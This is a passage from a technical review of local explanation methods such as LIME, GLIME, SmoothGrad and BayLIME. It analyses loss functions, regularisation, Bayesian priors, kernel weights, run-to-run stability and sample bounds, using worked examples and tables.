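Yeh and colleagues also used infidelity to design new explanations. One removes random squares from an image instead of scattered pixels, because neighbouring pixels reveal much of what a single missing pixel contained. They measured infidelity on 50 images per dataset, using the same random squares. On handwritten digits, the new explanation scored 0.46, compared with 1.20 for KernelSHAP and 1.88 for Integrated Gradients. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it scored 2.27, compared with 5.78 for KernelSHAP. They acknowledge that this result is expected, because the new explanation minimises the quantity they measured. They also rescaled every explanation to its best size before scoring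 it, so the scores do not measure whether the coefficients had the right magnitude.

A study with 16 people provides more independent evidence, though its design favoured the new method. Yeh and colleagues trained one classifier to rely on a picture of a bird or frog and another to rely on a caption beside it. Participants saw an explanation and had to say which half of the image the classifier used. They were right 88% of the time with the lowest-infidelity explanation and between 47% and 53% of the time with gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, about the same as guessing. The perturbations for the lowest-infidelity explanation removed either the left or the right half of the image, so it measured the effect of the same two halves that participants had to choose between, while the other methods scored individual pixels.

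### Probability, log-odds or label

The loss also depends on which output of the model f stands for. Tan and colleagues and Sundararajan and colleagues define f as a number between 0 and 1, such as a class probability, while Agarwal and colleagues allow any real number. A classifier usually computes a score sᵣ for each class r, called a logit, and then applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total. *ECSEL* (2026), which proposes a classifier built from readable equations, derives how a probability responds to a feature. In terms of ordinary slopes, the result is

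∂p꜀ = p꜀ · ( ∂s꜀ − Σᵣ pᵣ ∂sᵣ ).

A feature raises the probability p꜀ of class c only if it raises that class's score by more than the average increase over all classes, weighted by their probabilities. When p꜀ is close to 1, class c dominates this average, so the difference between its own increase and the average is close to 0. With two classes, the slope of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the slope of the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).

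Suppose a text classifier's log-odds are k + 4A + 2B, where A and B are 1 if two particular words are present, and the constant k comes from the rest of the document. With fair-coin masks over the two words, squared error and a free intercept, the coefficients of A and B are:

| Target | k = 4, where p = 0.99995 at x | k = −3, where p = 0.95 at x |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.010 and 0.008 | 0.68 and 0.22 |
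| Log-odds | 4 and 2 | 4 and 2 |
| Predicted label (1 or 0) | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

When k = 4, the probability stays above 0.98 even with both words removed, so both probability coefficients are almost 0. The ratio of A's coefficient to B's is 1.3, although A contributes twice as much evidence as B. When k = −3, the ratio is 3.1. The log-odds coefficients are 4 and 2 in both documents because the log-odds are linear in the mask.

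Fitting the explanation to labels loses the most information. When k = 4, every mask has the same label, so both words get a coefficient of 0. When k = −3, the label is 1 exactly when A is present, so B gets a coefficient of 0. Gradient matching would give 0 for both words, because the label is constant on either side of the decision threshold.

If the user wants to know what would change the classifier's confidence, small probability coefficients are correct for the first document, because removing these words would barely change it. Log-odds suit a user who wants to know how much evidence each word provides. But on that scale, a rise from 0.999 to 0.99999 counts about as much as a rise from 0.09 to 0.91, so reducing squared error can then mostly mean fitting differences that have no practical effect. A probability that the computer rounds to exactly 1 also has infinite log-odds, which no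 regression can use.

Explaining a class's raw score avoids saturation, but two classifiers that always give the same probabilities can then have different explanations. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that adding the same amount to every class's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If that amount depends on the input, it can change the gradients of the scores. Subtracting one class's score from another's removes the shared amount and gives the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

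Explaining a ratio instead of a raw score can also change which parts of an image appear to matter. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) warns that a raw score may respond positively to evidence for several classes. In its example, evidence for "locomotive" in an image lowers the probability of "passenger car". An explanation of the ratio can show this effect, but an explanation of the passenger-car score alone can miss it.

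*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) compared attribution methods on three datasets and found that their performance was consistent whether they explained logits or probabilities. In a two-class model, the gradients of the probability and the log-odds rank the features identically at any one input, because they differ only by the factor p(1 − p), which is the same for every feature. The finding is consistent with the example above, where the coefficients change in size and ratio but keep their order.

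### Cross-entropy

Another way to obtain coefficients in log-odds is to change the surrogate and the loss together. Let the surrogate's probability be q(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−w₀ − wᵀz)), as in logistic regression, and minimise the cross-entropy

E[ −f log q − (1 − f) log(1 − q) ],

where f is the model's probability. Setting the derivatives to zero gives E[f − q] = 0 and E[zⱼ(f − q)] = 0 for every feature. These are the same conditions as for squared error, except that q is now a curve instead of a straight line. If the model's log-odds are linear in z, the curve can match f exactly, and the coefficients in the example are again 4 and 2.

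Han and colleagues mention cross-entropy as a possible loss, although it breaks their rule that the loss must be zero when the surrogate equals f. When f is 0.5, for example, the smallest possible cross-entropy is 0.69. Subtracting the minimum at each perturbation makes the loss satisfy the rule without changing the fitted coefficients, because the minimum does not depend on w.

Cross-entropy and squared error on the log-odds give different results when the log-odds are not linear. Near a good fit, cross-entropy weights a squared error in the log-odds by about p(1 − p)/2, so these errors matter little when p is near 0 or 1. Suppose the log-odds are −2 + 4A + 2B + 8AB, where A and B are 1 if the corresponding word is present and 0 otherwise. If each word is kept with probability 1/2, squared error on the log-odds gives coefficients of 8 and 6. Cross-entropy gives 4.3 and 2.2, close to the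 effect of adding each word on its own. The last term has little effect on the cross-entropy fit because removing it lowers the log-odds with both words present from 12 to 4, but the probability only from 0.99999 to 0.98.

Cross-entropy uses probabilities directly, so it can also handle an output of exactly 0 or 1. But if every output is 0 or 1, there may be no best surrogate. In the earlier example with k = −3, word A predicts the label perfectly, so increasing its coefficient always brings q closer to the labels. The coefficient grows without limit unless the regression penalises its size.

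## What does the regulariser do to the explanation?

A penalty keeps the coefficients of a cross-entropy fit finite. It can also stabilise a fit from few samples and keep an explanation short. But it changes the population explanation, by an amount that depends on the size of λ relative to how much the perturbations vary each feature.

### Shrinking, subtracting and deleting

Take squared error, a free intercept that the penalty ignores, and independent features that all have the same variance v. For Gaussian noise v = σ², and for masks v = p(1 − p). Let m be the coefficients without a penalty, which for a smooth model under Gaussian noise are SmoothGrad. With the best intercept, the expected squared error is

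Var(f) − 2wᵀCov(z, f) + wᵀCov(z)w = constant + v‖w − m‖²,

because Cov(z) = vI and Cov(z, f) = vm. The regression therefore splits into a separate problem for each feature, which is to minimise v(wⱼ − mⱼ)² plus the penalty on wⱼ.

- Ridge adds λwⱼ². Setting the derivative to zero gives wⱼ = mⱼ · v/(v + λ), so every coefficient shrinks by the same factor.
- The lasso adds λ|wⱼ|. The solution moves mⱼ towards zero by λ/(2v) and stops at zero.
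- A counting penalty adds λ for each non-zero coefficient. Dropping feature j costs vmⱼ² in squared error and saves λ, so the feature keeps its full coefficient if |mⱼ| > √(λ/v) and otherwise gets 0.

For example, a linear model with slopes of 3, 0.8 and −0.3 has these slopes as its SmoothGrad at every noise level. With λ = 1, the penalties give:

| Penalty | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 0.8, −0.3 | 3, 0.8, −0.3 |
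| Ridge | 1.5, 0.4, −0.15 | 0.6, 0.16, −0.06 |
| Lasso | 2.5, 0.3, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Counting | 3, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0 |

Reducing the noise strengthens the effect of all three penalties, because the model's output varies less, leaving less squared error to weigh against the penalty. If λ stays fixed while σ approaches zero, a ridge explanation approaches zero instead of the gradient. Tan and colleagues keep LIME's other components, including its penalty, when they use Gaussian noise in practice. With λ = 0.001 and σ = 0.25, the ridge coefficients are 98.4% of their SmoothGrad values, which is close enough for most purposes, but at σ = 0.01 they would be only 9%.

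Ridge preserves the ranking of the features only because they all have the same variance and are independent. Suppose two features have slopes of 1 and 2, and their noise has standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. With λ = 0.1, their coefficients become 0.91 and 0.18, which reverses the order.

Correlated noise causes a different error. The ridge solution becomes (Σ + λI)⁻¹Σm, where Σ is the covariance of the noise. Suppose two features each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, but the model uses only the first, with a slope of 1. With λ = 1, ridge gives them coefficients of 0.37 and 0.28. The ridge penalty is smaller for two moderate coefficients than for one large one, so the unused feature gets about three quarters as much credit as the one the model uses.

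The loss for gradient matching is ‖w − m‖² plus a constant, so the formulas above apply with v = 1 whatever the noise level. Han and colleagues suggest adding a counting penalty to this loss to obtain a "SparseSmoothGrad" with few non-zero entries, and state that the resulting problem has no closed-form solution. For a linear surrogate, there appears to be one, which keeps the SmoothGrad entries larger than √λ in absolute value and sets the rest to zero. The same rule solves the finite-sample problem when m is the average of the sampled gradients. Their statement may still hold for a nonlinear surrogate, whose gradient changes from point to point.

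Their example fixes λ at 1, so it removes every feature with an average slope below 1. For a probability that changes by 0.05 per thousand of income, this would leave the explanation empty.

### When small weights make a small penalty large

For independent masks, ridge multiplies each coefficient by

p(1 − p) / (p(1 − p) + λ).

With fair coins, 1,000 samples and the LIME package's penalty of 1, λ is 0.001 and the factor is 99.6%. Xplique, another explanation library, has a default ridge penalty of 2, which would give 99.2% with the same number of samples. Neither setting has much effect if every sample has a weight of 1.

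LIME's weights can change this completely, because moving them into the distribution turns the penalty λ into λ/Z, where Z is the mean weight. For fair-coin masks with the weight exp(−removed/τ²), Tan and colleagues give Z in closed form, and it simplifies to

Z = ( (1 + exp(−1/τ²)) / 2 )ᵈ.

Z falls exponentially with the number of features d. For d = 20, τ = 1 and λ = 0.001, p = 0.73 and p(1 − p) = 0.197. GLIME-Binomial gives every mask a weight of 1, so its ridge factor is 0.197/0.198, or 99.5%. LIME's weighted objective has Z = 0.0005, so its equivalent penalty λ/Z is about 2 and its ridge factor is 0.197/2.19, or about 9%. The two regressions use the same λ and represent the same neighbourhood, but GLIME-Binomial's coefficients are eleven times as large as LIME's.

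| Kernel width τ | Mean weight Z | Equivalent penalty λ/Z | GLIME-Binomial keeps | LIME keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.0015 | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| 1 | 0.0005 | 2.0 | 99.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.0000014 | 730 | 94.6% | 0.002% |
| 0.25 | 0.00000095 | 1,050 | 0.01% | almost nothing |

At a width of 0.25, even GLIME-Binomial loses nearly all of the effect, because p(1 − p) is then far below λ.

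Ridge shrinks every coefficient in the population explanation by the same factor, so a user who looks only at the five highest-ranked segments would not notice the shrinkage. It matters when someone reads the coefficients as effects or compares them between images. With τ = 1 and λ = 0.001, a segment that truly changes the probability by 0.5 gets a coefficient of 0.41 if LIME cuts the image into 10 segments and 0.04 if it cuts the image into 20. The surrogate also fits worse. If ridge keeps a fraction k of each coefficient, the surrogate explains 2k − k² of the variance it would explain without a penalty, which is 17% for k = 0.09.

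Tan and colleagues describe LIME and GLIME-Binomial as converging to the same limit. This holds if λ shrinks to zero as the sample grows, or if GLIME-Binomial uses λ/Z in place of λ, but not if both methods keep the same fixed λ. The difference is hard to see in the convergence proofs because the proof for LIME divides the penalty by the number of samples, so the penalty vanishes in the limit, while the proof for GLIME keeps λ fixed.

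The released software also adds a fixed penalty to a sum that grows with the number of samples, so the two methods slowly converge. In the 20-feature example, LIME needs about 10,000 samples for its factor to reach 50% and about a million for 99%. Tan and colleagues observed this pattern on photographs, where the gap between the two explanations closed quickly at a width of 5 and slowly at small widths. They also measured the correlation between the explanations, but multiplying every coefficient by the same factor doesn't change the correlation, so it can be perfect even when one set of coefficients is eleven times as large as the other.

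Users who want to keep LIME's weights can divide them by their mean. This makes Z equal to 1, so the penalty has the strength the user chose.

The LIME package's default cosine weights do not have this problem. With 72 segments, their mean is about 0.50, so the equivalent penalty is 0.002 and ridge lowers the coefficients by about 1%. For tabular data with ten columns and the default kernel width, ridge lowers them by about 0.2%. But if the user reduces the tabular kernel width to 0.3, the mean weight falls to about one millionth and ridge removes more than 99.9% of each coefficient.

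Penalty settings in software are also on different scales. In scikit-learn, the Python library that LIME uses, ridge adds its penalty to the sum of the squared gaps, while the lasso adds its penalty to half the average squared gap. With fair-coin masks, a lasso setting of 1 therefore reduces the size of every coefficient by 4, stopping at zero, regardless of the number of samples. When the model outputs a probability, no coefficient can exceed 1 in this design, so the population explanation is zero for every feature. A ridge setting of 1 with 1,000 samples shrinks each coefficient by only 0.4%.

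### Limiting the number of features

To choose K features with the lasso, Ribeiro and colleagues start with a penalty so large that every coefficient is zero, then lower it until K features have nonzero coefficients. The solutions found as the penalty falls are called the lasso path. They then refit the chosen features by least squares, which undoes the shrinkage of their coefficients.

In the earlier example, f = z₁ + z₂z₃z₄ with fair coins, the unpenalised coefficients are 1 for feature 1 and 0.25 for each of the others. Feature 1 enters the path at λ = 0.5. The others enter together at λ = 0.125. Feature 1's coefficient has reached only 0.75 at that point, and the refit restores it to 1.

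There is no good way to choose two features here, because features 2, 3 and 4 are equally important. In any finite sample, one of them enters the model slightly before the others by chance. The explanation then lists that feature and leaves out two that matter just as much, and a different random seed may change which one is listed.

When features are independent and have equal variances, even finding the best K features exactly is easy. The problem separates by feature, as above, so the solution keeps the K coefficients largest in magnitude. The lasso path gives the same K features, since features enter it in order of coefficient magnitude.

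The released LIME package offers three selection procedures, or the user can keep every feature:

- The lasso path works as in the 2016 paper.
- "Highest weights" fits a ridge regression with a very small penalty to all the features and, for masks, keeps those with the largest coefficients.
- Forward selection starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the fit.

By default, the package uses forward selection for up to six features and the highest-weights method for more than six. It then refits with its usual ridge penalty rather than plain least squares. Crucible XAI's *LIME Implementation Design* lists the same three procedures for a separate implementation of LIME. *Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations of Bayesian Predictive Models via Kullback-Leibler Projections* (2018) combines LIME with another selection technique, projection predictive variable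 selection, to explain Bayesian models, whose predictions include uncertainty about the model itself.

With independent masks, all three procedures in the package choose the same features in the limit, and dropping a feature doesn't change the other coefficients. Neither result holds in general when the weights make features dependent. In the two-segment example with the default image weights, A has a coefficient of 0.70 when the surrogate includes B and 0.60 when it does not. Asking for a shorter explanation can therefore change the coefficients of the features that remain.

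### A penalty as a prior belief

Ridge regression also has a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose that, before running the model, we believe each coefficient follows a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, and that the model's outputs scatter around the surrogate with Gaussian errors. The most probable coefficients after seeing the data are then the ridge solution. The penalty is the precision (one over the variance) of the prior divided by the precision of the errors.

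Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, use this to bring outside knowledge into the explanation. They replace zero with a prior guess μ for the coefficients, so the penalty becomes λ‖w − μ‖². For independent features with equal variances, the same derivation as before gives

wⱼ = k·mⱼ + (1 − k)·μⱼ, where k = v/(v + λ).

With LIME's weights, λ/Z again replaces λ. The explanation is a weighted average of the regression's estimate and the user's prior belief. Zhao and colleagues describe the prior's weight as a number of imaginary samples that the user had already collected. This is intuitive, but the number must be divided by the precision of the outputs. If a surrogate is typically off by 0.1, that precision is 100, and 50 imaginary samples have only as much influence as half a real one.

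BayLIME lets the user supply the guess and both precisions, everything except the precision of the outputs, or nothing. If the user supplies nothing, the guess is zero and the software estimates both precisions from the samples, which amounts to ridge regression with an automatically chosen penalty. Zhao and colleagues found this version indistinguishable from LIME in how well repeated explanations agreed.

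Informative priors improved agreement between repeated explanations. An experiment on house-price data repeated each explanation 200 times and measured how well the feature rankings matched, using the average explanation of similar inputs as the prior. LIME's rankings agreed poorly below about 200 samples. Full priors with a penalty of 20, in the software's units, raised the agreement, and a penalty of 200 raised it further. By the paper's formula for a single standardised feature with equal weights of 1, the prior supplies 17% of the coefficient at 100 samples with a penalty of 20, and 67% with a penalty of 200.

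They also drew 5,000 random pairs of kernel widths and found that explanations with informative priors changed less from one width to another. Neither result is evidence that the explanations are better. The prior does not depend on the random seed or the kernel width, so giving it more weight must eventually make the results agree, and a method that ignored the model and always returned μ would score perfectly on both tests. Changing the kernel width also changes the population explanation, so some of the sensitivity that a prior removes reflects real differences between neighbourhoods.

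The fidelity experiments are more informative. In one, the prior came from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients and the last convolutional layer of an image network to produce a coarse heat map. Zhao and colleagues averaged the heat map over each segment and rescaled the averages to match LIME's coefficients. To set the prior's precision, they counted each of the network's feature maps as one perturbed sample, discounted for its low resolution. For InceptionV3, whose last layer produces 2,048 maps of 8 by 8 from a 299 by 299 image, this gives a precision of 54.8.

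They then removed segments from the image in order of importance and recorded how quickly the predicted probability fell. They also ran the test in reverse, adding segments. Over 1,000 ImageNet photographs for each sample size, BayLIME did better than LIME and KernelSHAP, most clearly between 100 and 400 samples, and its advantage over LIME faded as the sample grew. One would expect this from a useful prior under a fixed penalty. However, Grad-CAM needs access to the network's internals, so this version of BayLIME is not model-agnostic.

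In the other experiment the right answer was known. The networks classified traffic signs and contained a backdoor, which is a small pattern that makes the network give a wrong answer chosen by an attacker. The prior came from NeuralCleanse, a tool that tries to reconstruct such patterns. Zhao and colleagues scored the explanations on 500 attacked images by their overlap with the true pattern (1 is perfect) and their average distance from it (0 is perfect):

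| Network | Measure | NeuralCleanse alone | LIME | BayLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | Overlap | 0.000 | 0.385 | 0.406 |
| BadNet | Distance | 0.121 | 0.212 | 0.178 |
| TrojanAttack | Overlap | 0.150 | 0.599 | 0.637 |
| TrojanAttack | Distance | 0.011 | 0.072 | 0.049 |

BayLIME had the best overlap, although the prior for BadNet missed the pattern entirely. That prior still helped because it was close to the pattern, and Zhao and colleagues had blurred it into a heat map that covered the surrounding area. The gains over LIME are about 6%, which is modest given that the prior came from a tool built to find this kind of pattern.

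### What a prior costs

A prior moves the population coefficient away from the unpenalised one by (1 − k)(μⱼ − mⱼ). In return it reduces the random variation between runs. If s is the standard error of the coefficient without a prior, the prior lowers the total expected squared error only when

(μⱼ − mⱼ)² < s² · (1 + k)/(1 − k).

When the data and the prior have equal weight, the prior's guess helps only if it is within about 1.7 standard errors of the true coefficient. A large sample makes the standard error small, so an equally weighted prior must then be very accurate to help.

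Small sample weights can give the prior far more influence than the user intended. In the 20-feature example with τ = 1 and λ = 0.001, LIME keeps 9% of the effect, so a BayLIME regression with the same weights and penalty gives μ a weight of 91% in each coefficient. An irrelevant feature with a prior guess of 0.5 gets a coefficient of 0.45. With ordinary ridge, the user could at least tell from the near-zero coefficients that something was wrong, but an explanation that mostly repeats the prior looks convincing.

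Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior can make explanations "consistently and robustly bad", but they argue that a prior is evidence and that discarding evidence without a reason is unwise. That is a fair defence of Bayesian inference, but an explanation has a narrower purpose than an ordinary estimate. A user who wants to know whether a network relies on a background patch needs to know how much of the explanation came from running the network. Reporting k, or the coefficients with and without the prior, would show this.

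G–LIME, the method of Li and colleagues, uses a global explanation of the model as its prior. It fits each local explanation with a modified elastic net, a regression that combines the ridge and lasso penalties. The ridge part pulls the coefficients towards the global explanation g instead of towards zero, and the lasso part removes features. With strengths λ₂ and λ₁ and independent features, the simplest version of this first computes the average

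aⱼ = (v·mⱼ + λ₂·gⱼ)/(v + λ₂)

and then moves it towards zero by λ₁/(2(v + λ₂)), stopping at zero. G–LIME finally ranks the features from the path of solutions as the penalty varies. Li and colleagues report more stable, consistent and accurate results than LIME on real-world tasks.

For photographs, the InterpretDL tutorial computes LIME explanations of 2,000 ImageNet images, with 3,000 samples each, and combines the explanations into global weights. This requires six million runs of the network, which would take roughly 12 hours at the tutorial's speed of about 140 runs per second, but the user has to do it only once per network. A segment of one photograph does not occur in another, so the software groups similar segments into clusters and uses the clusters' weights as the prior.

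The tutorial then explains one picture of a fish five times with 500 samples. With a ridge-type prior of strength 2, the explanations vary visibly less than LIME's.

That inaccuracy affects unusual predictions most. Suppose a feature usually lowers the output by 0.3 but raises it by 0.3 for this input. If λ₂ equals v, the two values average to 0, and the feature disappears from the explanation even without a lasso penalty. A feature that usually adds 0.5 but has no effect here gets 0.25. G-LIME therefore works best for inputs on which the model behaves as it usually does, and can hide exceptions that a local explanation could have revealed.

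## Why do LIME explanations vary between runs, and how many samples are enough?

Two runs of LIME on the same photograph can differ even before any masks are drawn, because the segmentation algorithm takes a random seed. According to the LIME package's documentation, the software picks a seed between 0 and 1,000 unless the user sets one, so LIME may rank slightly different segments in each run. Fixing this seed removes the difference, and the remaining variation comes from the random masks.

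The coefficients vary with the random masks only because the linear surrogate does not fit f perfectly. If f is exactly linear in the mask and there is no penalty, every sample with enough distinct masks gives the same coefficients. Otherwise the surrogate leaves errors, and in a finite sample these correlate by chance with some features, making their coefficients too large or too small.

For fair-coin masks with equal weights, the size of this chance error has a simple formula. Let e be the surrogate's error on a mask. The coefficient of feature j misses its population value by roughly the sample average of (zⱼ − 1/2)e, divided by the variance of zⱼ, which is 1/4. Since zⱼ − 1/2 is always 1/2 or −1/2, the typical size of the miss, called the standard error, is

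2s / √n,

where s is the standard deviation of e over all masks.

In the earlier example, f = z₁ + z₂z₃z₄, s is 0.25, so 1,000 masks give each coefficient a standard error of 0.016. Feature 1 has a coefficient of 1 and always ranks first. The other three all have a coefficient of 0.25, so their order varies randomly between runs, even though each estimate is accurate to within a few hundredths.

Some models need far more than 1,000 masks. The shape detector that Garreau and Mardaoui studied outputs 1 only if a mask keeps all K segments that the shape covers. They ran LIME five times on a handwritten digit, with 1,000 samples each time, and the coefficients were close to the theoretical values. But if K is 10, the population coefficient and the standard error are both 0.002. In 38% of runs, no random mask keeps all ten segments. The only sample with an output of 1 is then the original image,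 which the package uses as its first sample. That image contains every segment, so the regression cannot separate the ten that matter from the rest.

### Weights and effective samples

Tan and colleagues trace LIME's instability to its weights. Their example has 20 segments and 1,000 masks, and a mask that removes k segments gets the weight exp(−k/τ²), with τ = 0.25. A typical mask removes ten segments and gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Masks that remove at most one segment turn up about twice in 100,000 draws, so a sample of 1,000 usually contains none, and masks that remove two or more have weights of at most about 10⁻¹⁴. If the squared errors are around 0.1, the expected weighted loss is about 10⁻⁷, but in a typical sample the loss is no more than about 10⁻¹⁵. The penalty does not shrink with the weights, so it dominates the objective and pushes the coefficients towards zero.

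This calculation leaves out the package's first sample, the unchanged image, which has a weight of 1. Including it brings the total weight to at least 1. However, the unchanged image has no missing segments, so the information about individual segments still comes from masks with almost no weight.

We can work out what ranks the segments in this situation. When the penalty is much larger than the weights, the coefficient of segment j is approximately

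(1/λₛ) · Σ π(z) · ( f(x) − f(h(z)) ), summed over the sampled masks that remove j,

where λₛ is the software's penalty setting. Each additional removed segment divides a mask's weight by about nine million, so the mask that removes the fewest segments outweighs all the others. With 20 segments and 1,000 masks, it usually removes three or four. If the output falls without them, LIME ranks exactly those segments first, with equal coefficients, whether or not each of them matters. Another seed produces a different nearest mask and therefore a different ranking.

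At larger widths several masks share the weight, and the effective sample size measures how many equally weighted masks the sample is worth:

effective sample size = (Σπ)² / Σπ².

For fair-coin masks with weight exp(−removed/τ²), the mean weight and the mean squared weight are both products with one factor per feature. In a large sample, the effective sample size is therefore

n / (1 + (2p − 1)²)ᵈ,

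where p is the probability with which GLIME-Binomial keeps a feature at the same width. With d = 20 and τ = 1, p is 0.73 and the denominator is 48, so 1,000 weighted masks are worth about 21 equally weighted ones. A surrogate for 20 features has 21 numbers to estimate, including the intercept, so almost nothing is left to average out the errors.

| Weights | Masks drawn per effective mask, 20 segments | Masks drawn per effective mask, 72 segments |
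|---|---|---|
| exp(−removed/τ²), τ = 5 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| exp(−removed/τ²), τ = 1 | 48 | 1.1 million |
| exp(−removed/τ²), τ = 0.5 | 510,000 | 4 × 10²⁰ |
| exp(−removed/τ²), τ = 0.25 | 1.05 million | 5 × 10²¹ |
| LIME package default (cosine distance, τ = 0.25) | 1.12 | 1.04 |

The effective sample size is only a guide to accuracy, because it assumes that the surrogate's errors are about equally large on all masks. A surrogate fitted near x may have smaller errors there, which partly makes up for the smaller effective sample size.

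GLIME-Binomial avoids the loss altogether, because all its masks have equal weight.

### The ImageNet experiment

Tan and colleagues tested stability on 100 ImageNet photographs, each from a different randomly chosen class. For each photograph, they explained the most probable label from the image classifier ResNet18 10 times, using a different seed each time. They kept the segmentation fixed so that only the perturbations varied. To compare two explanations, they listed the 20 segments with the largest coefficients in each and computed the Jaccard index, which is the number of segments on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The index is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with no segments in common.

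With τ = 0.25, LIME's average Jaccard index was still about 0.4 after more than 2,000 samples. For one photograph, it was below 0.4 even with 16,384 samples. At an index of 0.4, two lists of 20 segments share about 11. If an image has only 40 segments, two random lists would share about 10 (an index of 0.33), so LIME's rankings may have agreed little more than random ones would.

GLIME-Binomial and GLIME-Gauss, which adds Gaussian noise instead of removing segments, both gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples. The results were similar for a small Swin Transformer, another image classifier. GLIME-Binomial was also more stable than LIME when explaining the language model DistilBERT's predictions on 100 texts from the IMDb film-review dataset.

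Tan and colleagues also switched off parts of LIME one at a time. Giving all masks equal weights made the explanations clearly more stable at widths of 0.25 and 0.5, while removing the penalty helped only a little. They attribute the small gain to the tiny mask weights, which leave the unpenalised regression close to having no unique solution.

These comparisons suggest that the weights cause most of the disagreement and the penalty contributes less. The penalty mainly shrinks the coefficients, as the λ/Z calculation showed, and the Jaccard index does not measure shrinkage because it depends only on which segments are on the list.

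Tan and colleagues also compared both GLIME methods with ALIME, a variant of LIME that computes the weights with a separate neural network. The table gives the top-20 Jaccard index for 128 samples and then for 1,024:

| Width or noise level | GLIME-Binomial | GLIME-Gauss | ALIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.952, 0.998 | 0.872, 0.911 | 0.618, 0.803 |
| 0.5 | 0.596, 0.772 | 0.875, 0.912 | 0.525, 0.688 |
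| 1 | 0.533, 0.725 | 0.883, 0.915 | 0.519, 0.660 |
| 5 | 0.493, 0.661 | 0.865, 0.910 | 0.489, 0.640 |

GLIME-Binomial explanations agree almost perfectly between runs only with the narrowest kernel. At a larger width of 5, two explanations with 1,024 samples each share about 16 of their top 20 segments, which is only slightly better than ALIME.

The results for GLIME-Gauss are also odd because they barely change while the noise level grows twentyfold. A network is usually much closer to linear under small noise than under large noise, so one would expect the surrogate's errors, and therefore the disagreement between runs, to depend on the noise level. Tan and colleagues do not explain why the results change so little.

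### A width that belongs to another distance

Tan and colleagues describe 0.25 as LIME's default width for images. The LIME package uses that default with cosine distance, which lies between 0 and 1 for masks. In their experiments they used Euclidean distance, citing the original LIME paper's recommendation for images. SLDS LMU's *LIME and Neighborhood*, a chapter of an online book, also reports that Euclidean distance is recommended for images and cosine distance for text.

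The change of distance matters because the Euclidean distance between a mask and the full mask is the square root of the number of removed segments. With 72 segments, it can reach 8.5, so a width of 0.25 is very small. For tabular data, where the package uses Euclidean distance by default, its width is much larger, at 2.4 for ten columns. Xplique combines Euclidean distance with a default width of 45, and its documentation warns that a width poorly matched to the size of the input makes all the similarities close to 0.

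Under the package's actual default, a mask that removes half the segments has a weight of 0.50. With 40 segments, the formula exp(−removed/τ²) gives the same weight at a width τ of 5.4. The closest width in the GLIME experiments is 5, where Tan and colleagues calculate that most masks over 40 segments have weights of around 0.45. LIME and GLIME-Binomial are almost the same regression at that width, so the last row of the table suggests a Jaccard index of about 0.66 for default LIME with 1,024 samples. This estimate comes from a neighbouring setting, but it is well above 0.4. Even at 0.66, about four of the top 20 segments change from one seed to the next.

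The instability that Tan and colleagues measured occurs when a user switches the package to Euclidean distance but keeps the default width, so it does not apply to LIME under the package's default settings.

The kernel, the function that turns distances into weights, also differs. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_timeseries*, part of an explanation library that builds on LIME's regression code, defines LIME's kernel as the square root of exp(−D²/τ²). The square root halves the exponent, which gives Garreau and Mardaoui's formula, exp(−D²/2τ²). With Euclidean distance and a width of 0.25, each removed segment multiplies the weight by e⁻⁸, or about 1/3,000, instead of by e⁻¹⁶ as in the GLIME paper's formula.

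Tan and colleagues based their implementation on the official LIME code, so their LIME runs may have used the larger weights. One result suggests that they did. At a width of 1, LIME was about as stable with its weights as without them. By the paper's formula, 40 segments at this width would require 2,300 masks for each effective one, so the weights should have made LIME much less stable. With half the exponent, the number is about ten. At a width of 0.25, even the larger weights are too small, because each removed segment multiplies a mask's weight by 1/3,000 and masks typically remove 20 segments. The explanation for LIME's poor results at that width is therefore the same with either set of weights.

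### When perfect agreement contains no information

The kernel matters more for GLIME-Binomial, whose entries at a width of 0.25 are the highest in the table. By the paper's formula, a sample at this width almost certainly contains only copies of the original image, so the penalised regression gives every segment a coefficient of 0. The 20 "most important" segments are then whichever ones the software lists first in a tie. Ten runs would agree completely without having tested any segment.

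With half the exponent, the probability of removing a segment is about one in 3,000. A sample of 128 masks would then remove only about two segments in total, so two runs would agree mainly because neither had tested most of the image. A sample of 1,024 masks would remove about 14, and these would differ between runs. If the software breaks ties by position, agreement should decrease as the sample grows from 128 to 1,024 masks, because each run would move different segments up or down the ranking.

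The reported index instead rises from 0.952 to 0.998. It should be close to 1 from the start under the paper's formula and fall under the halved exponent, so neither version fully explains the numbers. The entries at 0.25 are therefore weak evidence that GLIME-Binomial finds the important segments in a few hundred samples. Reporting how many masks removed anything alongside the Jaccard index would show whether the explanations had any basis.

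The rows for larger widths do not have this problem. At a width of 0.5, the paper's formula gives p = 0.98, so 1,024 masks remove each segment about 18 times. The index of 0.77 in that row comes from actual tests of the segments and is a more realistic measure of GLIME-Binomial's performance.

### What the theory guarantees

Several theorems state a number of samples that is enough to bring the whole list of coefficients within a distance ε of the population explanation, with probability at least 1 − δ. Leaving out constant factors, the numbers are:

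| Method | Sufficient number of samples | Source |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, cosine distance, no penalty | max(M, M²) · d⁷ · exp(4/τ²) · log(8d/δ) / ε² | Garreau and Mardaoui |
| LIME, weight exp(−removed/τ²) | d⁹ · 2⁸ᵈ · exp(8/τ²) · log(4d/δ) / ε² | Tan and colleagues, main text |
| The same | d⁵ · 2⁴ᵈ · exp(4/τ²) · log(4d/δ) / ε² | Tan and colleagues, appendix |
| GLIME-Binomial | d⁵ · exp(4/τ²) · log(4d/δ) / ε² | Tan and colleagues |
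| C-LIME | d · log(d/δ) / min(εσ², εσ³/‖x‖, ‖x‖, 1/σ²)² | Agarwal and colleagues |
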